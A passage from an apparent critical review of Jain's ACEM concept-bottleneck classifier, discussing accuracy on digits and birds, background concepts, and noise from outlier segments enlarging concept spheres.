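| Concept bottleneck model | ACE clusters | 0.735 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

On the digits, ACEM comes close to the model with proper labels, but the last row suggests that the clusters contribute little to this result. When the class is predicted from plain concept values alone, switching from the dataset's labels to ACE's lowers accuracy by almost 20 points. ACEM's vectors can probably carry the missing information outside the concepts, so the concepts explain the prediction less reliably. The gain in alignment over an ordinary network is also small.

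The results also depend on the activation space. When Jain clustered the segments with a simple network trained only on the digit task, ACEM's accuracy fell to 0.898 and its alignment to 0.79.

Jain attributes the slightly lower accuracy on birds to background clusters such as forest and sea. One concept for the black-footed albatross was water, which helps identify a seabird but would mislead the model about an albatross on land. The explanation is plausible, but accuracy is only one point below the ordinary network's, and Jain reports no repeated runs for the birds.

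The spheres may add further noise, because a single stray segment can greatly enlarge one. If 39 segments lie within a distance of 2 from the centre and one lies at 5, the radius is 5. In two dimensions, that makes the area more than six times as large, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the increase is enormous. Many images could therefore be assigned a concept they don't contain. Jain suggests removing background concepts by their size and frequency, or by TCAV scores from an ordinary network trained first, but tested neither.
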